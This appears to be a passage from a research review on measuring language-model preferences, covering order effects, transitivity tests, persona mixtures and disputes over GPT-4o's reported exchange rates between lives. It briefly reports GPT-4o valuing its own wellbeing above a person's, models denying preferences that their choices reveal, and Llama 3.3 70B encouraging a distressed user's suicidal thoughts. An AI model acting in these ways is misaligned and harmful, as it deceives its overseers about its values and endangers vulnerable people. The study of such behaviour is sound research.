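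Suppose GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders for every sum from $2,000 to $8,000. It could not be indifferent between the car and each of these sums, because with transitive preferences it would then also be indifferent between $2,000 and $8,000. Either it would have no settled comparison within that range, or a bias toward answering "A" would be hiding weak preferences, as in the table. This evidence also doesn't support the word "learned", since neither the improved fit nor the switching shows anything about training.

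Buchanan and Foster tested a case in which indifference is the only reasonable attitude. They offered twelve models, all publicly available in June 2026, the same investment portfolio as both option A and option B. Their index compares the probabilities of the two letters:

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)).

An even split scores 1, while a model that answers "A" 80 per cent of the time scores 0.4. Models' scores on this measure were among the weakest results in their study, although the same models ranked different portfolios almost perfectly consistently. The result confirms that models can respond to a tie by favouring one letter. The reply by Mazeika and colleagues depends on the converse, that a model which favours one letter must regard the options as tied, and the result does not establish this.

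### How much the format changes the answers

Other features of a question besides the order of its two options can affect the answer. Khan and colleagues tested several of them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They wanted to know whether surveys can establish which cultures a model's opinions resemble.

One experiment used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four possible answers on a scale. The researchers reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important", or asked models for the full text of the answer instead of its number. They then converted the answers to a range from 0 to 1 and measured the average shift. The shifts were often larger than the differences between people in 15 countries, which have a standard deviation of 0.114 on the same range.

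In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked models to rate cover letters for technology jobs, a task similar to one employers might give them. GPT-4o had rewritten the letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The researchers selected 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions and changed one feature of the question at a time.

| Change to the question | Effect sizes across the six dimensions | Dimension with the largest effect | Dimensions with p < 0.01 |
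|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the two letters together or separately | 0.025 to 0.168 | Indulgence or restraint | 3 |
| A scale of four, five or six points | 0.031 to 0.088 | Indulgence or restraint | 4 |
| The role of hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | Long- or short-term orientation | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or no reasons | 0.015 to 0.770 | Long- or short-term orientation | 3 |

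The effect sizes for joint rating and for giving reasons are differences between two averages. Those for scale length and role measure the spread of three averages, so sizes in different rows are only roughly comparable.

Some of these changes give a model more to base its rating on. Writing two or three sentences of reasons does this, and so does the hiring manager's role, which comes with a description of an organisation "focused on improvement and progress". That description is a reason to favour a letter with a long-term outlook, and the role had its largest effect on long-term orientation. The length of the scale has the least bearing on the merits of the letters, and changing it has small effects, at most 0.088. The cover-letter experiment therefore supports a more modest conclusion than its largest effects alone would. The reversed survey scales are stronger evidence, because the questions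 and the available answers keep the same meaning.

Khan and colleagues also asked models to answer as a typical person from a given country. With a simple instruction, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. In a further test, they grouped 65 countries by some of the six cultural dimensions and checked whether the groups matched those based on all six. With only a few dimensions, the match was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so this result does not count specifically against language models.

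### A neutral option for questions about lives

Khan and colleagues then examined the reported exchange rates between human lives. They suspected that GPT-4o appeared to value lives differently by nationality partly because it had no way to answer that they were equal.

They used the 11 countries from the original exchange-rate analysis and asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another. They tested a four-point scale, from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", and a five-point version with "No preference" in the middle. They asked about every pair of countries in both orders, repeated the procedure three times, and averaged the ratings for each country on a scale from 0 to 1.

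With the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. With the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others, as in the original study. Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o consistently values lives equally when it can choose a neutral answer.

The result is strong evidence that the response options affect GPT-4o's answers, but it does not show what GPT-4o's preferences are. If the letter or position of an option had determined the forced answers on the four-point scale, averaging over both orders would have brought every country close to 0.50. A hierarchy remained, so unless it was due to chance, something about the countries influenced the answers. GPT-4o may have weak preferences that it does not report when a neutral answer is available, or it may associate some countries more closely with people in need of rescue.

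The question format may also produce the neutral answer. Developers train assistants to treat people equally, and "No preference" is the obvious way to do that on a five-point scale. Each comparison also set one life against one life. Offering GPT-4o one life against ten would be more informative, because a model that values all lives equally should choose the ten, whereas one that avoids comparing nationalities might still answer "No preference". Khan and colleagues also note that they average ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues derive exchange rates from fitted utility curves.

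Neutral options do not always make such a difference. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) adds the answer "Prefer not to answer" to comparisons that test for social bias. Models use it, but the balance of their preferences rarely shifts by more than 5 percentage points, and when they give a definite answer, they favour much the same options as under forced choice. This is compatible with the GPT-4o result, because GPT-4o never gave a definite answer, which left no preferences to compare. A researcher who counts neutral answers as ties may therefore report equality where one who looks only at definite answers reports a bias.

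### Order and format effects in newer models

Most of the models discussed so far date from 2024 or early 2025. Measurements from 2026 suggest that order effects are small in many newer models but still large in some.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models change an answer to agree with a user, includes an unusually detailed check of whether the order of the options affects the answer. Each model answered each question 33 times, 21 with the options in one order and 12 in the other. For 82.7 per cent of the combinations of question and model, the model gave the same answer every time. On average, models chose an option only 2.1 percentage points more often when it was listed first.

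GPT-5 mini was the main exception in a separate check on the follow-up questions. Its answers shifted towards the last-listed option by 12.9 points in forced choices and 23.3 points in yes-or-no questions, but towards the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its answer openly. A single rule for expressing indifference, such as "always pick the first", would not explain a bias that changes direction with the format, although a model could in principle learn a different rule for each format.

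The answers to these questions are verdicts, which may be more stable than preferences between outcomes. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) finds that, on questions about values, changing the labels or order of the answers has a larger effect than rewording the question. It suggests that models have learned preferences for the labels themselves, since numbers on a survey scale usually indicate how strongly someone agrees.

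Wang and colleagues also find large position biases in several of the 20 models they test, which range up to GPT-5.4. After they correct for the bias, more capable models still have stronger preferences, so position bias alone probably doesn't explain that trend.

GPT-4o's average confidence in the comparisons by Mazeika and colleagues is 90.3 per cent, which limits how many of them the letter alone can decide. A pair that the letter alone decides contributes 50 per cent to this average, and no pair can contribute more than 100. If s is the share of pairs that the letter alone decides, then 0.5s + (1 − s) must be at least 0.903. The letter alone therefore decides at most about 19 per cent of the comparisons, even on the assumption most favourable to the critics. If the way of asking produces the rest of the order, it must do so through the meaning of the question.

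### What paraphrasing cannot detect

A question can also be ambiguous about whose preferences the answer should reflect. A language model can't use a kayak, so if one of the outcomes is "You receive a kayak", the model might answer as itself, as the user, or as people in general would. If GPT-4o always answers as a typical person would, its utilities will be orderly, but they will describe its estimate of a typical person's preferences.

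The robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues would not reveal this. Translating the question into Korean, adding typos or renaming the options "Red" and "Blue" leaves "you" as ambiguous as before. If the model interprets "you" the same way each time, its answers will match across all the versions.

The reason is easiest to see if we write the utilities from version k of the question as

uₖ = v + s + eₖ,

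where v is the model's own valuation of each outcome, s is a distortion common to every version, and eₖ is noise specific to one version. If the noise has the same variance in each version and is unrelated to anything else, the correlation between any two versions is

Var(v + s) / (Var(v + s) + Var(e)).

With Var(v + s) = 0.95 and Var(e) = 0.05, the correlation is 0.95. It is the same whether the stable part, v + s, is all the model's valuation, all distortion, or a mixture. A high correlation therefore shows that the noise is small, but it doesn't show how much of the stable part is the model's valuation.

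To detect a shared ambiguity, researchers have to compare versions of the question that resolve it differently. They could ask which outcome the model would prefer for itself, which it would prefer for the user, and which most people would choose. If the three rankings differed, the original question left the model to decide whose preferences to report. The questions about saving lives have a similar problem, because they may not make clear what happens to the people in the option the model rejects.

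## The view that a model holds many orderings, not one

A third view holds that when a question leaves open whose preferences to report, a model often answers from different points of view on different occasions. On this view, each answer follows a consistent ordering of the options, but the ordering changes with the point of view. A single set of utilities fitted to all the answers would then be an average that need not match any of these orderings. Statistical tests of repeated choices lend this view some support, as does the argument that language models produce text by playing characters.

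### How consistent orderings add up to a cycle

Suppose a model can rank a horse, a kayak and a parrot in three ways. For transport, the order is horse, kayak, parrot. For ease of upkeep, it is kayak, parrot, horse, and for company, it is parrot, horse, kayak. Whenever someone asks the model to choose between two of them, one of these orderings determines the answer. The table shows the results when each ordering determines a third of the answers, and when transport determines 60 per cent and the other two 20 per cent each.

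| Choice | Orderings that favour it | Share with equal frequencies | Share with transport at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | Transport, company | 67% | 80% |
| Kayak over parrot | Transport, upkeep | 67% | 80% |
| Parrot over horse | Upkeep, company | 67% | 40% |

If the model uses each ordering equally often, it usually picks the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the parrot, and the parrot over the horse. These majority preferences form a cycle even though each ordering is transitive. This is Condorcet's paradox, which Condorcet analysed in elections. If each ordering always gives the same answer, a cycle needs at least three orderings, because with only two, the more frequent one determines every majority preference.

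With transport at 60 per cent, the cycle disappears, but the shares still fit a single ranking badly. The model chooses the horse over the kayak 80 per cent of the time and the kayak over the parrot 80 per cent of the time, so we would expect it to choose the horse over the parrot at least as often, but it does so only 60 per cent of the time. A mixture of orderings can therefore be detectable from the choice probabilities even when there is no cycle.

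### A test for a single ranking

In a September 2026 paper, Chawla and colleagues looked for such traces in seven models with published weights, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B. Depending on the task, the models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the pedestrian a self-driving car should sacrifice, the city with the larger population, or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. The researchers asked about every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes.

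The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If p(x, y) is the probability that the model chooses x over y, the condition is:

if p(x, y) ≥ 1/2 and p(y, z) ≥ 1/2, then p(x, z) ≥ max(p(x, y), p(y, z)).

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If x scores higher than y and y scores higher than z, the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. A Thurstone model also satisfies it if every option has the same variance.

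Cattelan's review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) also defines two weaker conditions. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires only that p(x, z) be at least as high as the smaller of the other two probabilities, and weak stochastic transitivity requires only that p(x, z) be at least 1/2. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that the weak condition is the same as transitivity of the majority preference. The example with transport at 60 per cent breaks the strong and moderate conditions but satisfies the weak one.

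Any finite set of answers will sometimes break the strong condition by chance, so Chawla and colleagues compare the violations with what a single noisy ranking would produce. They first give each item a Borda score, which is its average share of wins against all the others. They then calculate how far, on average, p(x, z) falls short of what the condition requires. To get the single-ranking baseline, they fit a curve in which an item's chance of winning can only rise with its lead in Borda score, and generate 1,000 artificial sets of answers from it. The curve has no prescribed formula, so the test does not depend on Bradley–Terry being exactly right. However, the test uses the Borda score as an approximation of the hidden utility.

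In nearly all combinations of model and task, the observed shortfall was larger than chance would explain. Pooling answers given as a "comedian" with answers given without a role could itself mix two orderings, so the researchers repeated the test separately for each wording and order. The shortfall still exceeded chance in every case, at the 5 per cent significance level or better, so neither the assigned roles nor order effects can account for the excess.

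Their example of a violation comes from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

### Unequal noise and genuine cycles

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Mazeika and colleagues' utility model in *Utility Engineering* does not meet the second condition, because it gives each outcome its own variance. Unequal variances can violate strong stochastic transitivity even when the ordering stays the same.

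Suppose that x, y and z have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and variances of 0.01, 0.01 and 4. The Thurstone formula gives

p(x, y) = Φ(0.5/√0.02) ≈ 0.9998

p(y, z) = Φ(0.5/√4.01) ≈ 0.60

p(x, z) = Φ(1/√4.01) ≈ 0.69.

The strong condition requires the last figure to be at least 0.9998. It is far lower because the utility of z varies so much between answers that every comparison with z is fairly close. Yet there is one ranking throughout, with x above y and y above z.

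But unequal variances can't explain majority cycles, because a Thurstone model never produces them, whatever its variances. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) shows that a wider family of models, which includes Thurstone models, also satisfies the moderate condition. The shortfalls are evidence against Bradley–Terry and other models with equal noise, but not against the model that Mazeika and colleagues use. Majority cycles or violations of the moderate condition would count against both kinds of model.

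This view relies heavily on the GPT-OSS example, because the results of the test for each wording and order include no count of majority cycles. Fifty items form 19,600 triples, and some will show a cycle by chance. Chawla and colleagues describe only the choice between the old woman and the athlete as strong. If the other two choices were nearly even, unequal variances and chance could have produced the cycle. For example, suppose the old woman's utility has a mean of 0.3, the executive's 0.15 and the athlete's 0, with a variance of 4 for the executive and 0.01 for the others. The model would then choose the old woman over the athlete 98 per cent of the time, the athlete over the executive 47 per cent of the time, and the executive over the old woman 47 per cent of the time. In a limited sample, both 47 per cent shares could easily exceed 50 per cent. More answers on these two pairs would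 show whether the cycle is real.

Even a confirmed cycle would not exclude every model with one noisy score per option. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate this with four unusual dice:

- Die A has a 4 on four faces and a 0 on two.
- Die B has a 3 on every face.
- Die C has a 6 on two faces and a 2 on four.
- Die D has a 5 on three faces and a 1 on three.

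Die A beats die B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each die produces a single random score, but the score distributions have different shapes, which the bell curves of a Thurstone model do not allow.

A chooser that compares options on several attributes at once could also produce cycles. Makhijani and Ugander show that a majority vote over three attributes can reproduce any set of choice probabilities among three options. Such a chooser would use the same procedure for every answer rather than switch between orderings. A cycle can therefore rule out a Thurstone ranking without showing that the model holds several orderings.

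### How many orderings the mixture model finds

Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, the statistical model selects ordering k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ, to allow for dilemmas in which a language model picks at random, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry scores for that ordering. The overall probability of choosing x over y is

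P(x ≻ y) = Σₖ πₖ[αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)σ(θₓₖ − θᵧₖ)],

where θₓₖ is the score of x in ordering k, and σ is the function that converts a gap in Bradley–Terry scores into a probability.

The researchers summarise the weights as an effective number of orderings. Two orderings with equal weight count as 2, while weights of 90 and 10 per cent count as about 1.4. The table shows their estimates, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not converge well.

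| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

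The highest counts of orderings are uncertain because the model allows at most five, and in tests on artificial data it recovered up to four well but five less accurately.

Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes, so the number of orderings a model has can depend on the subject. Its moral ordering is easy to recognise, since it favours saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. It resembles the most common ordering in human answers to the same dilemmas, which 59 per cent of those answers follow. Another 26 per cent follow an ordering that favours law-abiding, high-status people instead. The mixture model seems to have found real moral disagreement here, but between people rather than within a model. The two main orderings for Gemma 3 12B match neither of these human ones and are hard to interpret.

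The factual tasks show that a model's answers can fit several orderings without reflecting several sets of values. It takes about three orderings to fit DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations. Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, ranks third in two of them and forty-first in the most heavily weighted one. Qwen 2.5 14B has similar trouble with Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral answers. But the mixture model gives the same kind of result in both cases, and the distinction comes from what the questions are about.

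The estimates also match the violations poorly. If mixed orderings caused most of the violations, models with more orderings should generally show larger ones. On half-lives, however, OLMo 3 7B has one effective ordering and the largest excess shortfall reported for any model, while DeepSeek-R1 14B has about four orderings and less than a third of that excess. On moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B has one ordering but a larger excess than GPT-OSS 20B, which has nearly four. Something else must cause at least some of the violations, and unequal noise is an obvious candidate.

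The best evidence for the mixture is how well it predicts choices it wasn't fitted to. Chawla and colleagues withhold all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fit the models to the rest, and repeat this until every pair has been tested. In most cases the mixture predicts the withheld choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin tosses. It gains most on moral dilemmas and half-lives. These gains are hard to attribute to the mixture's extra parameters, because the models are tested on pairs that weren't used to fit them. But neither single-ranking model lets the noise differ between options, as the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* does, so the comparison doesn't show whether the mixture would also predict better than that model.

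The mixture model also has no term for the wording of the question, so some of its orderings may reflect whether the prompt assigned a role, even though the violations persist within each wording. Each answer comes from a separate conversation, so the data contain only the choice probabilities for each pair. No one has observed a model following one of these orderings through a series of questions. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the orderings lack independent validation and suggest looking for them in models' written reasoning or internal activations.

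### Characters with their own preferences

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) supports a different argument for many orderings by describing a chatbot as a system that plays characters. Training teaches the model to continue a text plausibly, so if the text introduces a helpful assistant, the model writes what such an assistant would say. The same model can write as a jealous lover or a rogue AI, because its training data contain many examples of both.

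Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than choosing one in advance, and that the range narrows as the conversation continues. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object but answers each question without having settled on one. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. They conclude that a character can appear to have preferences, but the underlying system has none of its own.

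If this is right, researchers should be able to get orderly utilities for any character that a model can play convincingly. Mazeika and colleagues provide an example. To compare models' political values with those of politicians, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 political figures and party averages by putting a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual question.

The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left of American politics, have a correlation of 0.98. These utilities are therefore not just noise, since two erratic sets of answers would hardly agree so closely. The correlation between the utilities for Sanders and Donald Trump is only 0.13, so the utilities for Sanders barely help predict those for Trump. A single network thus produced very different orderings on request, with no change to its weights.

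*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this flexibility in 24 persona prompts that assign known priorities, such as improving one's own outcome while favouring greater inequality. Researchers can then compare the priorities they infer from a model's choices with the assigned ones.

The simulated politicians show that a good fit is not enough to establish that an ordering is the network's own. The network could still have its own ordering, just as a person who follows American politics could answer first as Sanders and then as Trump and still have firm opinions of their own.

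In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) searched two models' activations for preferences that different characters might share. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activations. They trained the probe on the default assistant, without a persona prompt, and then applied it to other characters.

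One of these characters was an "evil" persona, whose utilities have a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. If the probe had learned only the assistant's preferences, its predictions should also have correlated negatively with the evil persona's utilities. The correlation was weak but positive, at 0.243. For every other persona, the probe also beat the baseline set by the correlation between that persona's utilities and the assistant's. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across six personas, the probability of choosing the first task was about 95 per cent with this change and about 5 per cent with the reverse change.

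The characters therefore seem to share some of the machinery that represents a task as attractive, though they prefer different tasks. This makes it unlikely that each character has an entirely separate system of preferences. But Gilg and colleagues also found no clear signs of preferences common to all the characters, which one might expect to see if a single agent with its own goals were playing them.

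### The default assistant

Defenders of a single utility function can reply that the ability to play Trump matters little if the model rarely does so. Companies deploy an assistant, and Mazeika and colleagues obtained their main results without assigning any role. One set of utilities predicts 92 per cent of GPT-4o's held-out choices, so roughly the same character seems to answer nearly every time. If each question called up a new character from a wide range, the answers would resemble the mixed rankings of the horse, the kayak and the parrot. The argument by Shanahan and colleagues is also weaker here, because they focus on models that have not yet been trained as assistants.

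*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives this reply some support. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and recorded the activations for each. In all three models, the main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the default assistant. The assistant was close to one extreme, with consultants and reviewers near the same end and ghosts and bards near the other. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant's end, the models became more willing to adopt other identities.

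Lu and colleagues also measured how far models moved along this scale during conversations. Coding, practical instructions and other well-defined tasks kept them close to the assistant. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the models' nature, often moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B gradually left the assistant's usual range and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers conclude that later training moves a model towards the assistant but holds it there only loosely.

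A request to choose between "A" and "B" is a short, well-defined task, so preference surveys probably measure the assistant where it is most stable. Their results may describe the model's preferences well in a coding session but badly in a long, emotional conversation. Mazeika and colleagues tested the effect of context with software-engineering text, the kind of material that keeps a model in its default character. Lu and colleagues measured activations and behaviour but not utilities, so it is uncertain how much a model's ranking of outcomes changes when it drifts away from the assistant character.

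## Are the exchange rates between human lives real?

The claim by Mazeika and colleagues that drew the most attention was that GPT-4o is willing to trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan.

The claim is a good test case for the three views. If a model has a single utility function, the exchange rate should stay about the same when the wording of the question changes but the choice doesn't. If the way of asking produces the pattern, the rate should change with the wording. If a model answers from several points of view, using two names for the same people could lead to two different rankings.

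### How a ratio comes out of a fitted curve

The outcomes in these experiments have the form "N units of X", such as 500 people from one country being saved from a terminal illness. The researchers obtain a utility for each outcome from forced choices, as before. Then they fit a curve for each X:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Because ln 1 = 0, b is the utility of a single unit. The slope a measures how quickly utility rises with the logarithm of the number. Every tenfold increase adds the same utility, about 2.3a, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

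An exchange rate is the pair of quantities at which two curves reach the same height. To find how many lives from country X equal one life from country Y, set the utilities equal:

a ln N + b(X) = b(Y), so N = exp((b(Y) − b(X))/a).

Suppose one life from Y has a utility 0.7 higher than one life from X. With a slope of 1, N is exp(0.7), or about 2. With a slope of 0.3, N is exp(0.7/0.3), or about 10, even though the utility gap between single lives is the same. The ratio is larger because each additional life adds less utility on the flatter curve, so it takes more lives to make up the difference. A rate of ten to one can therefore mean that a model gives great weight to nationality or little weight to the number of lives.

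The individual choices behind such a rate can show only a moderate preference. If both utilities have a variance of 0.5 and differ by 0.7, the model picks the person from Y over the person from X about 76 per cent of the time. But the rate is not just an artefact of the arithmetic, because with a slope of 0.3, five lives from X still have a lower utility than one life from Y, and the model would save the one rather than the five in about 59 per cent of its answers.

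A flat curve also magnifies the effect of fitting errors on the exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues exclude any person or group for which the mean squared error of the logarithmic fit exceeds 0.05, a typical error of about 0.22 in utility. If b were wrong by that much, the rate would be wrong by a factor of 1.25 with a slope of 1, but by a factor of 2.1 with a slope of 0.3. The actual error in b should be smaller, since the fit averages over several quantities. But the rule only removes cases where the curve has the wrong shape, so it doesn't reduce the magnification.

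The two curves can also have different slopes, in which case there is no single exchange rate. For example, if the slope is 0.3 for X and 1 for Y, and the gap is still 0.7, the calculation equates one life from Y with ten lives from X. But it equates one life from X with half a life from Y, which is a rate of two to one. According to the paper, each published figure combines the calculations in both directions, so that it is the reciprocal of the figure for the opposite exchange. A single figure may therefore represent a wide range of rates at different quantities.

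### The figures for GPT-4o

The best-known chart shows GPT-4o's exchange rates for lives from eleven countries, with Japan as the reference point. Nigerian lives rank highest, followed by those from Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a similar chart for religions, GPT-4o trades about ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

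A third chart covers the wellbeing of named individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years, a unit from health economics that weights each year of life by the person's health. GPT-4o places its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which Mazeika and colleagues call a degree of selfishness. It also places the wellbeing of another AI agent above that of Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin. The researchers note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly, and conclude that the exchange rates reveal values that direct questions miss.

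### What "willing to trade" would mean

In the online discussion of the preprint, Olli Järviniemi objected to using fitted curves to say that a model is "willing" to make a trade. Someone who hears that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life will expect it to recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person when advising on a military conflict. They will also expect it to count each Japanese life saved ten times as heavily when comparing charities, and to accept a death rate ten times as high for American employees as for Japanese ones when running a company whose work occasionally kills people.

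Researchers could test all three predictions by simulating the situation and varying the nationalities. The paper's method instead takes one-letter answers, fits a bell curve to each outcome, fits a logarithmic curve to the means, and finds where two such curves have the same value. Järviniemi thought this provided very little evidence for any of the predictions.

Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the logarithmic fits are very good and that the analysis excludes cases where they are not, so converting the answers into exchange rates loses little information. He added that the questions are about saving people with a terminal illness, not simply "preferring" people from one country, and that several phrasings gave very similar results. Another reply defending the paper compared the model to a person who says "I hate people from country X", which most of us would find worrying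 even without evidence of violence.

The comparison is a fair defence of studying stated values. But it supports only the claim that GPT-4o answers short hypothetical questions as if one Japanese life were worth ten American ones, which is weaker than the paper's claim. A close fit shows that the curves summarise the answers accurately, but Järviniemi questioned whether the answers predict anything else.

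### A choice or two pieces of news

The blogger nostalgebraist, who reran some of the experiments with the published code, made a more detailed criticism that starts with the wording of the question. The prompt introduces the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer. One option might be that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness and the other that 500 Muslims are. The prompt does not establish that the 500 Muslims die if the model picks the Christians.

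A model could therefore take the question to be about which of two pieces of news it would rather hear, and news carries information beyond the event it reports. In nostalgebraist's example, the news is that either a Nigerian or an American has been cured of malaria. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so the surprising part is the cure, which is good. In the United States, the surprising part is the infection, which suggests an outbreak.

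This could produce an exchange rate even if a model valued every life equally. Suppose it values each life at 1. The Nigerian report is then worth 1 to it. From the American report it infers an outbreak that will cause 0.8 further deaths on average, so that report is worth only 0.2. Someone who inferred the value of a life from the model's answers would conclude that it values Nigerian lives five times as highly as American ones.

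Mazeika replied that the experiment used terminal illness, not malaria, and that because people die of terminal illness everywhere, learning that some people in a country have it implies nothing further. The blogger disagreed, having chosen malaria only as a clearer example of a general problem.

The country ranking offers some support for the criticism. It runs roughly from poorer to richer countries, as one would expect if GPT-4o's answers reflected how badly people needed help or how likely they were to recover anyway. The religious ranking is harder to explain this way, because it is not obvious what a Christian's recovery would imply about the world that an atheist's would not.

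The blogger also tried a cruder comparison on GPT-4o mini, between saving a Muslim who would otherwise die and receiving $30. The model chose the money with 68 per cent probability. When asked to explain, it wrote that the money was a tangible benefit, and that the question didn't make clear how saving the life would affect its own circumstances. That sounds like a reaction to news. But when the order of the options was reversed, the model almost always chose to save the life.

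The result in this example did not replicate consistently. Mazeika put the same question to GPT-4o mini and found a probability above 95 per cent for saving the person. When nostalgebraist ran it again, identical inputs sometimes gave about 60 per cent for the money and sometimes about 90 per cent for the life. Both sides agreed that nearly all the sums of money ranked below the lives in the full experiment. The example shows how a model might misunderstand the question, but it can't show how often that happens.

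### The reworded question

To remove the ambiguity, nostalgebraist added the fate of the other group to each option. In the first, 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness and 500 Muslims die from it. In the second, 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die. If models had understood the original question as a choice between lives, they should have read this version the same way.

The table shows the rates that nostalgebraist published for GPT-4o.

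| Exchange rate | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

Every rate moved towards 1. The rate between the countries at the two ends of the list fell from about twelve American lives per Nigerian life to two. The order did not change. Nigeria still ranked above Japan, which ranked above the United States, and Muslims still ranked above atheists, who ranked above Christians. The blogger found the same weakening in GPT-4o mini but did not list its rates. In the question about $30, GPT-4o mini now chose to save the life with a probability above 99.9 per cent, whichever option came first.

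The new wording may have made GPT-4o give less weight to nationality, or it may have made the model more sensitive to the numbers of lives. With a gap of 0.55 between one Japanese and one American life, a slope of 0.3 gives a rate of 6.3 and a slope of 1 gives a rate of 1.7, almost exactly the two figures in the table. The reworded question mentions both numbers in each option, which could make a model more sensitive to them. The published comparison doesn't include the slopes, so either explanation could be right, or both in part. In either case, the ratio is not a fixed property of the model.

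Even with the original wording, nostalgebraist's rerun gave 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, while Mazeika and colleagues found roughly ten. One difference is that nostalgebraist read the probabilities of the two letters directly instead of sampling answers. Mazeika reported nearly identical rates across his team's own runs. A gap this large is not surprising, because the ratios are so sensitive to the slope.

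The fitted utilities also contain obvious errors. In the reruns, some fits ranked $600,000 above $800,000. The blogger suggested building the assumption that more is better into the fit. Mazeika considered a few swaps between neighbouring amounts normal for noisy data, and noted that they mostly disappear when researchers ask about every pair. He also wanted to fit the utilities first, as a separate step, so that researchers could discover whether they follow a logarithmic curve. That approach is reasonable for describing a model's answers but less suited to estimating a ratio precisely.

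Wording also complicates the claim about selfishness. GPT-4o's "self-valuation" is the utility it assigns to quality-adjusted life years for "you". In a smaller test on GPT-4o mini, nostalgebraist found that the model valued benefits to "you" most. It valued them much less when a note said that "you" meant an AI assistant, and much less still when the prompt said "an AI assistant" without "you". Nobody in the exchange tested this on GPT-4o itself, but if it behaves the same way, part of its apparent selfishness comes from reading "you" as a person.

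### Baselines, "who would otherwise die" and reasoning

Mazeika disagreed that the two wordings should give the same result. He explained that the team had deliberately written the options as observations so that a model would evaluate each one against an assumed baseline state of the world. An option that also includes 500 deaths describes a different state, so he saw no reason to expect the same utilities.

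If this answer is right, the measurements hold up, but the interpretation by Mazeika and colleagues is weaker. They describe the results as the value GPT-4o places on lives in the United States, China and Pakistan, and call them morally concerning biases. But if the rates measure how welcome a piece of news is, given everything it implies, a high rate for Nigeria may be compatible with valuing all lives equally. Mazeika replied that "valuing lives from country X above country Y" was still a fair description of such a result, though he acknowledged that others might disagree.

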